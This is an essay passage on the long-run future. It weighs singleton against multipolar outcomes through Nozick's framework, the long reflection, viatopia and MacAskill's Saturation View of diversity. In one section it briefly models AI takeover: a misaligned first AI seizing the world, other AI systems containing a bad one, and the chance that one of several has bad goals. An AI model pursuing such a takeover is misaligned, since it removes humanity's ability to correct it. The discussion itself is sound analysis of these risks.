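Competition between ultimate values may have no such judges. Suppose one society designs minds that want nothing except work, and another keeps minds that also want music. If the first society grows faster and takes over the second, this shows which society was better at growth and war, but not that a life without music is better. There may be nobody left who misses music. The winners will say they are content, but they will be judging by the values that won.

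Neither Mill nor Hayek thought that an idea or tradition must be good because it wins out over others. Mill called it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution, and noted that rulers had crushed the Reformation at least twenty times before Luther. Hayek extended the argument from markets to whole traditions, arguing that they spread when the groups that follow them prosper and grow. But in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) he noted that cockroaches have also survived for a long time, and denied that traditions that spread this way must be good.

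Assadi similarly argues that fitness and moral desirability are different properties in evolutionary futures. They may be correlated, but it would be strange to assume without further argument that the correlation is perfect. The difference could matter a lot, because the best possible future might be many times better than a merely good one. If the best were worth 1,000 and competition reliably led to a pleasant world worth 100, nine-tenths of the possible value would be lost.

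Defenders of competition can answer that the founders of a locked singleton would be no better at choosing good values. They would have to choose before the experiments had been run, and could never correct a mistake. This is the strongest use of Mill and Hayek in the comparison, but it is an argument against permanence, which a self-revising singleton would also avoid. It gives less support to letting competition determine which values prevail, because competition can also end an experiment before anyone has learned from it.

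### Several AI systems instead of one

Recent arguments for a multipolar future apply the same reasoning about mistakes to advanced AI. If the first very powerful AI has faulty goals and takes over the world, nobody can correct the mistake. If it is one of many, its developers can fix the fault in later systems, and other AI systems can help contain it. Developers also have less reason to cut corners on safety if coming second does not mean losing everything.

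How much it helps to have many AI systems instead of one depends on whether attack is easier than defence. Suppose there are ten equally powerful systems, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of having bad goals. A singleton built in the same way would also have a 30 per cent chance of having bad goals. If one bad system could ruin the world, the multipolar future would be far more dangerous, since there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of the ten is bad (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). But if good systems could contain bad ones unless the bad ones were in the majority, the risk would be only about 5 per cent. In practice the systems would not be independent, because developers who use similar methods are likely to make similar mistakes. This would reduce the benefit of having many systems.

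Even if most of the systems began with good goals, those that spent resources on helping people would be outcompeted by those that didn't, like Bostrom's hobbyists. So having many systems may make the early years safer without making the long run any better. Weaker powers might also band together against whichever one was ahead. That would make a multipolar world more likely, but it wouldn't show that such a world was worth having.

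*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a funder of research on decentralised AI, compares the two futures more directly. It lists several dangers of a single power besides value lock-in. Ruthless people would fight their way to the top of an organisation that held ultimate power, a single accident or break-in could be disastrous, and one organisation would probably test its AI less thoroughly than a whole community of outsiders. Rival states might even start a war to prevent the takeover, although that is a risk of the transition rather than of an established singleton. The essay also describes the dangers of a multipolar future, including cheap biological weapons, repeated attempts at takeover, and competition that leaves everyone worse off. It concludes that a multipolar future might well be the lesser evil and deserves more study, but does not claim to have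 shown that it would be better.

The essay proposes to reduce harmful competition by making agreements easier to make and enforce. At present people have to find someone who wants to trade, settle the terms, and make sure the other side keeps its word. Personal AI assistants could do most of this for them. If the assistants could read each other's code, they could also check in advance whether a promise would be kept, though the nuclear-inspection contest shows that code written to cheat can look honest. With such tools, many independent parties might solve problems that now seem to need a central authority. But the essay hopes for a world in which people, companies and AI systems cooperate through shared institutions and norms. This resembles competition within rules that all the parties accept, and rivalry would not decide which values survive.

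## The case for many ways of life under common rules

Some writers reject both extremes and propose a world in which everyone lives under the same few rules without sharing the same values. The rules would stop the powers from conquering one another, and each community could live by its own ideas and revise them.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) proposes a thought experiment in which you can create any world by imagining it, and you then live there. Everyone else in it has the same power, so anyone who prefers a different world can create it and leave. A world is stable if nobody in it can think of a lasting alternative they would rather live in. Exploitation would be hard to sustain in a stable world, because people in other worlds would offer the exploited person better terms. Nozick compares this to firms competing for workers, and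 argues informally that people would receive about what their presence was worth to the others.

The nearest real-world equivalent is what Nozick calls the framework. People may found any community they like, join any that will admit them, and leave when they want to. Nobody may impose a way of life on outsiders. Communities can be strict with their own members. A commune may refuse to let members opt out of equal sharing, and a religious town may restrict which books circulate. A central authority stops communities from invading each other, settles disputes they cannot resolve peacefully, and enforces each person's right to leave.

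Nozick thought no single society could be best for everyone, because people differ too much. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Picasso and dozens of others, and asks the reader to describe one society that would suit them all. Would it be urban or rural? Would it be safe, or full of danger and chances for heroism? The argument applies even if there is an objectively best life for each person, because these lives may be so different that no one community has room for them all.

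Even if there were one best society, Nozick doubts that anyone could design it in advance. He prefers a "filter", a process that starts with many candidates and removes the bad ones. Under the framework, people try living in various communities and abandon or alter the ones they dislike. This partly solves a problem with open competition between ultimate values, where only the winners are left to judge the struggle. Here the residents judge, and a community shrinks because people leave it. A later generation can also revive an abandoned idea more easily than evolution can bring back a lost mutation.

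Migration is an imperfect measure of which society is better, though. In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, Larks imagines two societies, one of which raises many children while the other raises none and is very slightly happier. The children grow up and move to the happier society, which therefore looks better, although it could not survive without its neighbour.

### The long reflection and viatopia

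The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed something similar to Nozick's framework, but as a transitional stage, whereas Nozick's could last forever. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which *What is existential security?* quotes at length, divides humanity's strategy into three phases. People would first make the total risk of existential catastrophe low and keep it low. They would then hold a "long reflection" on what kind of future is best, and only afterwards carry out their conclusions.

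*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill imagines ten billion people spending ten thousand years debating what is valuable, a short time for a civilisation that might last billions of years. They would settle as little as possible in advance and would not begin spreading to the stars. AI systems could supply arguments and new experiences, but people would make the moral judgements. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell a machine to work out what is right and then do it. If people still disagreed after the debate, different parts of civilisation could pursue different ideals, or everyone could take a share of the universe and trade.

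Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, argues that nobody could run such a period without governing the whole world. Many small choices in the same direction add up within decades to changes that are too hard to reverse, and preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war. People would also get used to a static world of debate, and the reflection might never end if a small group could veto ending it. Ord hopes that a "bare minimum" of binding international constraints would be enough for security. That seems possible if the constraints cover only a few drastic actions, such as settling other star systems, but then much of the ordinary change that Hanson describes would continue during the reflection.

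Larks worries that people would think less well without growth or expansion. War and commerce punish people who badly misunderstand the world. Without that pressure, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or useful for demanding resources, and society might fill with moral propaganda. Larks would prefer people to reflect while the economy grows and civilisation expands. But that gives up the proposal's main benefit, because expansion could spread a moral mistake across the galaxy before anyone noticed it.

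A shorter reflection would ease both worries. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that with AI assistance, a few years might bring more progress than humans could make in a thousand. But Stefan Torges, writing for Forethought in November 2026, holds that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". *The Long (Self-)Correction* likewise denies that people's main problem is a lack of time to think. It holds that people have many flaws that only a long process could correct, if anything can. If that is right, speeding up arguments would help only a little.

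In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill generalises the long reflection. A viatopia is a stage at which society is well placed to reach a nearly ideal future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. A society can prepare for a future it hasn't chosen, just as a teenager who hasn't chosen a career can still see that a good education will help. MacAskill's provisional list of what would help a society includes wealth, very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win.

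The newsletter version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If such an outcome is worth 100, a viatopia needs an expected value of at least 50. A society with a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 90, and otherwise worth 0, qualifies with an expected value of 54, while a society certain of a pleasant future worth 30 does not.

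A world government could be a viatopia, because the definition does not depend on how many powers there are. Even a ruler about to lock in one set of values might qualify, if those values were likely enough to be right. MacAskill guards against overconfident rulers by using the probabilities that a highly intelligent, well-informed observer would assign. He expects such rulers to fail the test because generation after generation has been sure of its idea of a perfect society, which later generations have found appalling.

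### Abundance and the temptation to take everything

Powerful groups would have to accept common rules even when they might hope to win outright. Eric Drexler (2024) argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that enormous growth could make sharing more attractive than victory. He measures value logarithmically, so every doubling of resources is worth the same amount.

Suppose two powers each hold half of the world's resources, and new technology is about to multiply the total by 1,000. If they split the new total equally, each becomes 1,000 times richer, a gain of 3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. A power that took 90 per cent would become 1,800 times richer, but its gain would be only 3.26. Now suppose trying to take 90 per cent might start a conflict that left the aggressor with what it has today, a gain of 0. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of such a conflict is below about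 8 per cent (1 − 3 ÷ 3.26). If the total grew by only 50 per cent, the attempt would be worthwhile at any risk up to nearly 60 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that value grows with the logarithm of resources. If value is linear instead, the aggressor in the thousandfold case should accept a risk of up to about 44 per cent, because extra resources are worth as much as earlier ones. Someone who wants a comfortable life will soon have enough, but someone who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy people will always have a use for more. The argument is therefore weakest for people with ambitious moral goals, who might most want to take over.

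Drexler acknowledges other limits. Abundance does not satisfy people who want power over others. The parties must also foresee the growth and treat it as one decision, since a series of small expansions would bring back much of the temptation at every step. A power that is happy with its own share may still fear its neighbour's share. Drexler thinks defences could remove that fear even when resources are very unequal, but leaves the case for this to other work.

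### A thin singleton

The main difficulty for all these proposals is that the rules must be enforceable against everyone. If one community can ignore the ban on conquest, the others are safe only until it decides to attack. Someone must therefore be able to defeat any party that breaks the rules or tries to become strong enough to break them later. Such a power can prevent every threat to its supremacy and decide who holds which territory, so it is a singleton by Bostrom's definition. A self-enforcing treaty between all the parties could also be one. Enforced pluralism is a thin singleton, meaning one that has final power over everyone but uses it for very little.

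Bostrom could readily accept this, since his examples include a minimal singleton. The proposals still differ in how much they fix and who may revise it.

| Arrangement | What is fixed | What can change, and who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Value-locked singleton | One set of values | Only what those values leave open |
| Self-revising singleton | The authority's supremacy | Its goals, perhaps by a vote of its inhabitants |
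| Nozick's framework | Joining and leaving are voluntary | Each community's way of life, by its members; details of the framework, by some method Nozick does not specify |
| Long reflection | No drastic irreversible steps for now | Moral views, through debate; afterwards, whatever people agree on |

Nozick holds that his framework should be permanently "fixed as voluntary", though its details can change. *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk* similarly argues that reflection needs some kind of lock-in, because later events would probably undo any success without it. So defenders of common rules also want to make something permanent. But they can argue that a rule about joining and leaving excludes far fewer ways of life than a complete set of values does, and does less damage if the people who chose it were wrong about what is good.

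The rules are still not neutral. MacAskill has written that if some lock-in is unavoidable, the locked-in values should be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objects that accepting deep moral disagreement means tolerating closed-minded and morally cautious people as well. A community that thinks moral experiments are wicked would not feel at home in a world organised to encourage them. Nozick's framework accommodates such a community better because it lets people stagnate if they wish, but it would still force a community that regards leaving as a grave sin to let its members go.

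A thin singleton that only kept the peace would still let Bostrom's strivers outgrow his hobbyists. In a passage that Larks quotes, MacAskill suggests that international rules might limit such growth by stopping any country from becoming too populous, so that no culture could dominate the rest. Larks points out that the most attractive countries might then have to turn migrants away, in which case migration would no longer show where people wanted to live.

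### Who guards the enforcer?

An authority strong enough to protect every community could also rob them. Nozick mentions this problem but leaves it to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* describes a criticism by the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who thinks a state is the wrong guardian. Its taxes might ruin communities that produce little surplus, and it would have to make further decisions to guarantee a right to leave. Kukathas prefers anarchy, which removes the enforcer but also leaves nobody responsible for stopping a conqueror.

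One possible reply is to make the enforcer stronger than any community but weaker than all of them together. Suppose it has 30 per cent of the world's military power and each of twenty communities has 3.5 per cent. If the enforcer became tyrannical, nine communities could outmatch it with their combined 31.5 per cent. Nine predatory communities could also outmatch an honest enforcer, but their eleven intended victims would have strong reason to join it, giving that side 68.5 per cent. The arrangement fails if the enforcer can win allies by favouring them, since six favoured communities would bring its side to 51 per cent. An enforcer that the communities can overthrow is also no longer strictly a singleton, so this safeguard gives up some of the certainty that made a singleton attractive.

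### Is leaving a real option?

People who join a community as adults have some idea what they are accepting, but most members of a lasting community would be born there. Nozick admits that "If you don't like it here, leave" is a much weaker answer than "don't join", because people become attached to where they live. They may also owe their community for their education, or have families who depend on them. Children have to learn that other communities exist, but their parents may think it vital that they don't. Nozick suggests contracts that compensate members when a community changes its character. These would help adults who negotiated before joining but do little for anyone born there.

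A stronger enforcer could pay for journeys, guarantee every child some outside education and inspect closed communities. Each measure would make leaving easier but give the authority a larger role. Leaving would be harder in space, where moving to another star system might take longer than a human lifetime.

Nozick would also let people sign away their own freedom, even to the point of becoming slaves. If everyone did so, he expects the framework would start working again when the next generation grew up. But a civilisation whose members never died and had stopped having children would have no next generation.

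### Beings designed to stay

A right to leave does not help people who have been made not to want to leave. Nozick noticed this problem in his thought experiment, where a person might imagine a world full of "abject slaves" whose greatest wish was to live in that world. No other world could tempt them to leave. He therefore added a rule that nobody may imagine people in a way that the imaginer knows will make them want to stay.

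He left the rule out of the real framework because he assumed that people there could not create whomever they wanted. A civilisation able to design minds could create whomever it wanted, so his reason would no longer apply.

Communities might also disagree about whether a created being had been wronged. *For A Deep Reflection* contrasts total utilitarianism with critical-level views, which count a life as good for the world only if its wellbeing is above some threshold. Suppose a community creates a million minds, each with a wellbeing of 1. Total utilitarians would count this as adding a million to the value of the world. Someone with a threshold of 5 would count it as subtracting four million, and would consider it a disaster even if the community was proud of it.

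The authority could ban the design of minds that cannot want to leave, as Nozick did in his thought experiment. This would exclude the contented slaves while leaving most communities alone, and it seems a small addition to the right to leave. It would not settle the dispute over the million minds, who might be free to leave but prefer to stay. To settle that, the authority would have to decide which lives are worth creating, or the communities would have to bargain over it.

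## Is diversity valuable for its own sake?

Whoever decides which lives to create, whether one authority or many communities, could repeat the best life they know of or create many different ones. Most theories of value favour repetition. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft paper by MacAskill from joint work with Christian Tarsney, argues that this is a mistake and proposes a theory on which variety can make a world better even if it makes nobody in it better off.

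### Variety and Homogeneity

MacAskill describes two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, and hardly any two are alike. They differ in body, personality, interests and achievements, though the best-off are only modestly better off than the worst-off. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but they are all exact copies of the best-off person in Variety and live through the same history. MacAskill thinks Variety is clearly better.

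Two widely accepted principles together imply the opposite. Pareto holds that if the same people exist in two worlds, and some are better off in the first while nobody is worse off, the first world is better. Anonymity holds that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing.

Suppose Variety has just three people, with wellbeing of 98, 99 and 100. Now raise the first two to 100 and leave their lives as different as before. By Pareto, this improved world is better than Variety. Homogeneity also has three people at 100, so by Anonymity it is exactly as good as the improved world. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

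This derivation doesn't require adding up wellbeing, so it applies to theories based on average wellbeing or equality as well as to total utilitarianism. If a theory evaluates outcomes only by how well off people are, three different lives at 100 count the same as one life lived three times.

Whether diversity is valuable for its own sake has hardly mattered so far, because attempts to make people alike have usually made them worse off too. Digital minds could change that. A civilisation could search for the mind that produces the most wellbeing per unit of energy and copy it perfectly, and most theories would then imply that it should fill the reachable universe with copies.

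MacAskill offers several reasons to value diversity for its own sake. A world that endlessly repeats one wonderful moment would never contain a moment of love or creative insight that is very slightly less good, but still far better than anything anyone has yet experienced. This seems a great loss. Most people choosing an immensely long life for themselves would also prefer many different wonderful experiences to one repeated forever. And the thousandth journey to the South Pole seems a smaller achievement than the first.

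### How the Saturation View works

The Saturation View sorts experiences into types by what they are like, such as joyful or awed, visual or musical, but not by how good they are. It arranges these types in a landscape, with similar types close together. Each good experience adds "intensity" to its own place in the landscape and to nearby places, in proportion to its wellbeing. A saturation function converts the intensity at each place into value. This function always rises but flattens towards a ceiling, so each further experience of a familiar kind adds less value. The view calculates a separate total for bad experiences in the same way, and subtracts it from the good total to get the world's value.

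MacAskill illustrates this with a grid of nine cells, three by three. The central cell is for experiences that are barely good or barely bad, and the other eight are for stronger ones. A strong experience spreads its intensity equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. The saturation function is

φ(x) = x / (x + 1)

so an intensity of 1 gives a value of 0.5, an intensity of 3 gives 0.75, and no intensity gives as much as 1.

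Suppose a civilisation can produce 24 units of wellbeing. If it puts them all into one type in the middle of a side, they spread over six cells with an intensity of 4 in each, so the world's value is 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. If it divides them equally among the four types in the middle of the sides, the intensity is 4 in the central cell, 3 in each of the four side cells and 2 in each of the four corners. The value is then 0.8 + 4 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.67, or about 6.5.

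Adding more wellbeing of the same type cannot close this gap. With a hundred times as much wellbeing, the single-type world is worth about 5.99. It can never reach 6 because it adds nothing to the other three cells, whereas a varied world can approach 9.

Variety matters much less when there is little wellbeing. With a hundredth of the original wellbeing, the single-type world is worth 0.231 and the varied world 0.233, and the single-type world would be worth more if its type were only 5 per cent better. MacAskill wants the full theory to work this way too, roughly agreeing with total utilitarianism about ordinary choices and departing from it when near-copies exist in astronomical numbers. The view is also bounded, because the landscape has a limited total value.

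On the Saturation View, a second copy of a life is worth almost as much as the original, and so is a life that differs only trivially. Both lose value at the same rate as their numbers grow. In replies to readers of *The Saturation View*, MacAskill contrasts this with the idea that two identical experiences are really one. On that idea, a copy adds nothing, but a life with a differently coloured object in the background adds its full value, so the best future would be a huge number of almost identical lives. This is close to the monoculture that MacAskill set out to avoid.

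The theory's weak point is the landscape, because nobody has a measure of how far awe is from contentment. MacAskill says that the distances may simply be whatever gives plausible verdicts. The theory shows that someone can value variety consistently, but it can't settle disagreements about which differences matter.

### Was the idea new?

MacAskill writes that he knows of no existing formal theory of this kind that captures the value of variety, though he traces the idea back to Plato. In *Value Holism*, Chappell (2011) had already proposed the principle that "Multiple evaluands count for less the less distinct they are" (an evaluand is anything whose value we are judging), but he left open which differences count.

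*Valuing Diversity* (Livermore 2024, *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*) defends the closest competing view, "heteric welfarism", which counts the diversity of experiences as a good alongside the amount of wellbeing and its fair distribution.

In Livermore's main example, Copied Colonies, a society sends out ships carrying frozen embryos, each to found a colony of about a million people around another star. Under the Identical Plan, every ship carries genetic copies of the same million founders, which is easier and so lets the society build many more ships. Under the Unique Plan, there are fewer ships, but each has its own founders. Livermore stipulates that the Identical Plan produces more wellbeing, even after allowing for the risk that one flaw might destroy every colony, and that the colonists do not mind having duplicates elsewhere. Anyone who still sees something in favour of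 the Unique Plan values diversity for its own sake.

Livermore measures diversity with an index adapted from one by the economist Martin Weitzman. The calculation starts with any experience in the set, adds the one nearest to it, then the one nearest to either of those, and so on, and sums the distances. If two horses' experiences are 1 unit apart and an octopus's are 10 units from both, the diversity of the three is 1 + 10 = 11. An exact copy of either horse's experiences would add nothing.

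So a formal measure of the diversity of experience existed before MacAskill's draft. But Livermore gives no formula for weighing diversity against wellbeing and lists that trade-off as an open question. MacAskill's statement is correct if it refers only to a complete formula that ranks whole worlds, though a reader could easily take it as a broader claim.

### Capsules, genies and distant planets

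Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, ask whether diversity of every kind is valuable, even among objects without minds. In one of their thought experiments, the universe is about to be destroyed and humanity can save three objects in a space capsule. Nobody will ever see them. Baum and Owe would send a cup, a ball and a shoe rather than three cups. That choice might only reflect a wish to commemorate humanity, so they then imagine three unknown kinds of object that have never existed. They would still choose one of each.

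In a second thought experiment, a box makes its contents as diverse as possible without changing anything else about them. Baum and Owe are somewhat drawn to a moderate amount of diversity instead, but suspect that this preference comes from taste or from the difficulty of imagining so much complexity. They tentatively conclude that more diversity is always better if all else is equal.

In the third experiment, diversity may conflict with wellbeing. A genie will rearrange the whole cosmos in the morally best way, and filling it with repeated patterns might produce the most wellbeing. One of the two authors would accept the repetition and use diversity only to break ties, while the other would give up only a little wellbeing for more diversity. Such small weights would rarely decide between a singleton and a world of rivals if one of them offered much better lives. MacAskill's formula can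 give variety far more weight, because at a large enough scale no amount of extra wellbeing of one kind makes up for a lack of variety.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) asks what we would hope for on a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or affect. He expects most people to hope for life rather than bare rock, many kinds of creatures rather than only microbes, and at least some beings who make art and wonder about the stars. He also hopes these beings would disagree with one another about ethics. He argues that many moral dilemmas have no single best answer, and that a farmer's ethical values are so bound up with the rest of the farmer's life that they can't be made to match everyone else's without changing that life too.

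Schwitzgebel admits that this is a vivid statement of a preference, not an argument for it. The philosopher Walter Veit objects that even a universally shared preference would not show that diversity is valuable in itself. That is true, but the same objection applies to happiness, whose value also rests on judgements that people find hard to give up. A more specific worry is that every step of the story except the last adds something besides diversity. A planet with forests and philosophers has more life and thought than a planet of microbes. The last step, from agreement to disagreement, changes only diversity, and there the intuition is less secure.

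### Is variety only useful?

People may favour Variety only because variety is useful. It helps societies learn and survive shocks, and it hedges against being wrong about what is good. Paolo Lammens, commenting on MacAskill's forum post on *The Saturation View* (2026), thinks we also count boredom twice, because we imagine being bored in Homogeneity when the stated level of wellbeing already accounts for any boredom. Another reader, commenting on Forethought's newsletter version, points out that people surrounded by their own duplicates could hardly have interesting friendships unless they were deceived about who their friends were.

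MacAskill replies that Homogeneity still seems worse to him after he sets these effects aside, and that people would choose a varied life even if they couldn't get bored. Lammens answers that nobody can really imagine being incapable of boredom, so the second example has the same fault as the first. This objection seems right, and it considerably weakens the argument from a single life.

Copied Colonies is a better test because each ship has a million different people on it, so nobody lacks company and no colonist ever needs to meet a duplicate. But the intuition is weaker there. One commenter on MacAskill's replies would not find it obviously worse to copy an improved Earth over and over than to create a more varied universe. Much of the horror of monoculture seems to come from imagining a thin, lonely life repeated, and that part would disappear if a whole civilisation were repeated instead.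 That leaves a milder feeling that the ten-billionth identical Earth adds less than a new kind of world would.

### Better for whom?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes particular people worse off and benefits no one. All one could say to them is that the universe is now more varied. Thornley quotes Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, which says we should ask of a utopia "How good is it to live in?" rather than how interesting it is to look at.

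MacAskill accepts that his theory violates Pareto and keeps only a restricted version, which applies when everyone's type of experience stays the same. He replies that strict Pareto also rules out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond their effect on people's wellbeing. Many other views therefore share the problem, but this reply will not persuade someone who thinks only wellbeing matters.

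Chappell replies more directly that total utilitarians already believe a world can be worse without being worse for anyone. They think it would be a loss if a large, happy population never came to exist, but they can't say it would be a loss for those people, who would never exist.

Thornley's objection is strongest when the same people would exist either way. Two long-run futures would have almost no inhabitants in common, so choosing the varied one would not make anyone's life worse. The objector would then have to rely on Anonymity, which is much less appealing than Pareto because it assumes that differences between equally good lives do not matter.

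A related objection is that valuing diversity can conflict with equal respect for people. Livermore imagines a medicine that can save either a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform one. Valuing diversity favours the small group, which seems unfair to the others. Livermore suggests that equal respect might settle that case, while diversity could still count when we decide who will come into existence. Most choices about the far future are choices about who will come into existence.

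### Varied tortures

If variety makes joy better, it might also make torture worse. MacAskill compares Diverse Hell, where everyone suffers in a different way, with Uniform Hell, where everyone is a copy of the person who suffers most. He weakly feels that Diverse Hell is worse. Baum and Owe also tentatively prefer one kind of agony to three, but find their intuitions unreliable here. A commenter on the forum post disagrees and would choose whichever torture hurts less.

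The larger difficulty is that additional similar suffering would count for less and less, just as additional joy does. In the toy model, the first unit of bad intensity in a cell subtracts 0.5 from the world's value, while the tenth subtracts only 0.009. If enough similar torture already existed, torturing another person would barely lower the world's value, although it would be just as terrible for the victim. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view.

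He mentions a variant in which all suffering belongs to a single type. That avoids the claim that Diverse Hell is worse, but it discounts suffering in more cases, since any torture would make every other torture count for less. The alternative is to cap how much joy can count in total, but not how much suffering can. Livermore prefers a similar view, which values diversity only among good experiences and gives suffering the same weight however common or rare it is. Enough suffering could then outweigh the best possible future, and preventing even a tiny chance of it could take priority over everything else. MacAskill finds this hard to accept too. But a theory that implies we should ignore the billionth victim seems worse than one that implies we should worry too much about disasters.

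### Lives in distant galaxies

On the Saturation View, the value of a new life depends on which lives exist elsewhere, including lives that nobody here could ever learn about. Tobias Häberli, in another comment on the forum post, finds this very hard to accept. A deep and happy life might add almost nothing if enough aliens had already lived similar ones.

MacAskill answers that each experience would affect only a tiny part of the landscape, so alien lives would matter only if they closely resembled ours and existed in enormous numbers. He adds that if perfect replicas of ancient Egypt had already existed trillions of times, this would seem a good reason to create something new instead. Häberli fairly objects that the theory's defenders can't dismiss such cases as abnormal, since they rely on equally large populations to criticise total utilitarianism.

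The problem is worse if the universe is infinite and contains every possible kind of experience infinitely many times, because then the whole landscape is already saturated and nothing anyone does can improve it. MacAskill suggests measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that another good life could still add an infinitely small amount of value.

A more practical answer is that the possibility of an infinite universe does not cancel the reasons we would have to prefer one future over another in a finite one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the universe is saturated in this way. If it is, their choice makes no difference, so they can decide as if it were certainly not saturated.

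### Different lives, different values

Even if variety is valuable for its own sake, this does not show that several powers are better than one. The theories of MacAskill and Livermore concern the variety of experiences or lives, and a world with many ruling values can still have few kinds of life. For example, a hundred rival powers might disagree about religion and justice while all filling their territory with the same efficient worker. A singleton whose one permanent aim was to create as many kinds of good life as possible would produce more variety than any of them.

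A future with one civilisation can be as diverse as a future with many, depending on what we count. Livermore imagines three people, each of whom has three experiences drawn from X, Y and Z. In the first world, Abe has X, Y and Z, Betty has X, Y and Y, and Caleb has X, Z and Z. In the second, all three have X, Y and Z. Each experience happens three times in both worlds, so they are equally diverse if we count experiences. If we count lives, the second world has no diversity. Livermore notes that Abe, Betty and Caleb could also be towns. If we extend this to civilisations, the first world resembles separate powers that each develop their own speciality, and the second resembles a singleton that gives every planet the same rich mixture.

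Livermore thinks lives are the natural unit, since it is hard to isolate a single experience from the life around it. MacAskill leans towards counting experiences. Neither counts civilisations, so on both theories separate powers would add variety only if they led to different lives or experiences.

If people's values shape how their lives feel from the inside, as Schwitzgebel's remark about the farmer suggests, a world where everyone shares one moral outlook will lack some kinds of experience. But a singleton could fix its own goals while letting its inhabitants hold very different moral views. The planet Schwitzgebel describes also requires only that its inhabitants disagree, which they could do under a single government.

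Variety can even require coordination, because it can be a public good, like clean air, which everyone wants but nobody has enough reason to supply alone. MacAskill imagines many beings who each try to make their own lives as good as possible and all discover the same best life. They all live it, and the world ends up much less varied than they would like. Suppose there are a hundred powers. Each can give its people lives worth 100 by copying the best known life, or lives worth 99 by developing a new kind. Each new kind of life is worth 0.05 to every power because it adds variety. A power that develops one alone gives up 1 and gains 0.05, so none does. If every power developed a different new kind, each would give up 1 and gain 5.

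A singleton could secure diversity by law, and so could a treaty that assigned each power a different part of the landscape. The argument assumes that there is one best life and that everyone finds it. If several very different lives were equally good, or people never agreed on which was best, they might spread out without a law or treaty. Whether competition makes ways of life more alike is a separate question.

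A singleton would have enough variety only if its founders valued a wide enough range of lives. MacAskill points out that a future full of joyful and diverse lives could still miss most of the possible value if all were recognisably human and none resembled the lives that aliens or AI systems might have. In the toy model, a future confined to one corner type can never be worth more than 4 out of 9. Founders who locked in their own idea of variety could easily make the future too narrow, because they would leave out whatever they had failed to imagine.

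Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* raises a more basic doubt about variety by design. It extends Hayek's argument against central planners, and holds that variety creates value because people discover what is worth caring about by living their own lives, so nobody could specify the valuable ways of life in advance. This is a good objection to a singleton that assigned everyone a way of life. It is a weaker objection to one that protected people's freedom to explore, but such a singleton could not promise any particular amount of variety.

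### Cruel and worthless ways of life

Some value systems would add nothing by being different. For MacAskill and Livermore, a power that wanted only to turn matter into paperclips and created no conscious beings would contribute no variety, because nobody would be there to experience anything. Baum and Owe might give the paperclips slight value, since they prefer a varied capsule even when nothing in it has a mind, but one of them would ignore this value whenever wellbeing was at stake.

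Cruelty is a harder case for the view that diversity is valuable for its own sake. If rarity counted in favour of every experience, it could be better to replace a common, happy life with a miserable one if the misery was unusual enough. Livermore therefore counts diversity only among good experiences. Schwitzgebel also limits the moral diversity he welcomes, and excludes Nazis.

Counting only good experiences does not fully solve the problem, because the people who inflict the suffering may enjoy it. In a simpler version of the toy model, each experience affects only its own cell. Suppose a cruel society's rulers have two kinds of pleasure found nowhere else, each with an intensity of 3. These add 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 to the value of the world. If all their victims suffer in the same way, the suffering subtracts less than 1 however many victims there are, so the society would count as an improvement.

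MacAskill's full theory lets some regions of the landscape be worth less than others, so it could avoid this result by giving such pleasures no value. Adding up suffering without an upper limit would also avoid it if there were enough victims. Either way, a cruel power would no longer count in a future's favour just because it differed from its neighbours.

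## Does competition preserve differences or remove them?

Even if a varied future is better, open competition would produce one only if the rivals stayed different. Ecologists have long studied a similar question about species, which sometimes drive their competitors out and sometimes coexist with them for a very long time. Their experiments show fairly well which conditions keep competitors different, but the results are a less certain guide to civilisations, which differ in what they want as well as in how they get resources.

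### Why complete competitors cannot coexist

In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1960) states the basic result: "Complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations that do not interbreed live in the same place and occupy exactly the same ecological niche, the one that multiplies even slightly faster will eventually replace the other. Hardin adds that no two real processes are exactly equal, so one population will always multiply slightly faster.

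He illustrates this with an imaginary savings bank that has only two depositors and pays one 2 per cent interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined savings reach $2 million, the bank takes half of each depositor's savings. These seizures represent limited food and space. Both depositors would get richer forever without them, but because of them the slower one's shrinking share eventually leaves it with nothing. If the depositors start equal and the bank pays interest yearly, the slower one's share falls to 0.1 per cent after about 70,000 years, which is a short time in evolution.

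Competition may reliably eliminate one of two rivals, but not always the same one. For more than a decade, Thomas Park and his collaborators kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species died out every time, but under some conditions which one died out varied, however carefully they controlled the experiment.

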